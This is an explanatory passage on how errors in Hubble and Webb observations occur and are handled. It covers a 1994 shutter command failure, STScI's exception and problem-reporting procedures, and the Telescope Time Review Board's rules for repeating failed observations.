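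About seven hours later, a command left over from an old test of another instrument sent the unit a stray line of data and left it unable to respond, so controllers' first attempt at recovery failed. Their second succeeded about 13 and a half hours after the original error. The faulty commands were due to run again on August 5, so staff prepared a recovery procedure and used it at the first opportunity after the expected failure.

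The other mistake was in the SPSS database, where somebody entering the setting for the shutter blades accidentally deleted other entries. The software then treated the exposures as observations of the sky, which meant opening the shutter and leaving the lamp off. Even if the camera had read out the exposures properly, they would have been nearly dark and useless for the calibration.

Nobody had reviewed these special commands, which were being used for the first time, and STScI's account calls this a procedural error. Operations staff also failed to report an error message that was not on the list of harmless messages.

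A review could plausibly have caught the first mistake, since the reviewer only had to compare the commands with the written restriction. Predicting exactly what would happen was harder, because the one-minute delay was not in the camera's design document. A test could also have passed despite the mistake. If the previous exposure had run in parallel with another instrument's observation, the schedule would have allowed two minutes for the readout, and the shutter would have moved after the readout finished. A reviewer would have found the separate problem of the deleted database entries only by checking the exposure type as well as the shutter commands.

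STScI opened a problem report to protect the shutter instruction against the same kind of failure. This was sensible because software can apply a known restriction every time, even when somebody forgets to arrange a review.

Another new procedure caused trouble later that month, when the Faint Object Spectrograph tested a different way of locating its target. Hubble's main computer rejected some of the small pointing movements the spectrograph requested. Engineers traced this to a flaw in the computer's software that could disrupt the timing of the spectrograph's commands. Reviewers would have been much less likely to catch this problem, because no written rule covered it.

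### Reporting a failure

When STScI detects a problem, it sends the astronomer an exception report, usually within several days. According to STScI's *What To Do When You Receive an Exception Report*, the astronomer has to download the data and check whether the target was as bright as expected, whether the signal was strong enough and whether anything else looks wrong. STScI's *What To Do When You Get an Exception Report for STIS* lists more specific checks for STIS, one of the spectrographs, such as comparing the recorded exposure times with the program and looking for unexpected changes in the amount of light detected.

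Astronomers may also find failures that STScI has missed. The Cycle 11 call warned that the institute's data quality reviews might not reveal some of them. A sharp image of the wrong galaxy may look normal to a reviewer who doesn't know which galaxy the astronomer wanted.

The astronomer files a Hubble Observation Problem Report, or HOPR, to report a failure or request another attempt. STScI's *Hubble Observation Problem Reporting* sets a deadline of 90 days after the failure. A report can concern how STScI prepared, scheduled, carried out or processed the observation. It goes to an analyst, the Program Coordinator and the Contact Scientist, and the lead astronomer should get an explanation within a month.

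In Cycle 11, STScI usually arranged a repeat automatically if the failure was clearly beyond the astronomer's control. It now considers a repeat only if the lead astronomer explicitly asks for one.

### Deciding whether to repeat an observation

The Telescope Time Review Board, a group of STScI staff, considers these requests. STScI's *Policies for the Telescope Time Review Board* sets out the rules for Webb and is adapted from the institute's January 2015 policy for Hubble. The board's members come from the divisions that schedule the telescope and support its observations, so they sometimes have to judge their own colleagues' mistakes. For Webb, a representative of STScI's Science Policy Division makes the final decision.

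The board normally recommends repeating a failed observation if STScI made the error or the telescope malfunctioned, but not if the astronomer was at fault. Webb's policy provides only for a "best-effort" attempt to detect astronomers' errors. If an astronomer enters the wrong coordinates and every reviewer overlooks the mistake, the astronomer still loses the observing time.

This rule gives astronomers, who usually know the target best, a strong reason to check their own programs. It is harsher when STScI's staff could easily have recognized the mistake. STScI accepts responsibility for incorrect information it gives astronomers, but not for failing to notice errors in what they submit.

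The board also considers how much of a program is complete. A repeat is unlikely if the astronomer already has more than 90 percent of the planned observations, unless the missing data are especially important. Losing one visit would leave a program of 20 equal visits 95 percent complete but a program of five only 80 percent complete, so the smaller program would have a better chance of a repeat. Webb's rules normally count only observations already made, so a failure early in a large program can still qualify for a repeat.

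STScI does not repeat failed snapshots, whatever the cause. Its *HST New and Important Features* also rules out repeating blocks of more than six consecutive orbits after observatory problems. When the board does approve a repeat, STScI normally releases the original data to the public, reasoning that data good enough for the astronomer's purpose would not need replacing.

A full set of problem reports, sorted by cause, would be the best available record of what review missed, but it would be incomplete and would probably understate astronomers' errors relative to STScI's. Astronomers who discover that they entered the wrong coordinates have little reason to file a report, since they can expect a refusal. They have much more reason to report an error by STScI.

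### Error rates for command loads

There appears to be no published error rate for Hubble's command loads. Before automation, there were four loads a day, or nearly 1,500 a year. A useful account would give how many loads contained mistakes and what proportion of those Goddard's final verification caught before transmission.

The closest evidence on such failures is a 2002 conference abstract in which Taylor and colleagues credited improvements since launch with producing "exceptionally clean command loads". The abstract gives no figures and does not define "clean", which could mean that Goddard rarely had to send a load back for correction or that few loads caused trouble on the telescope. Under the second definition, a load that pointed Hubble at the wrong star could still count as clean.

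Taylor and colleagues worked at STScI and were describing its systems, so they were well placed to notice an improvement. The failures of 1994 don't contradict them, because STScI had more than seven years to fix its procedures in between. But without an error rate for either period, there is no way to tell how large the improvement was or how much of it came from better software rather than more careful review.
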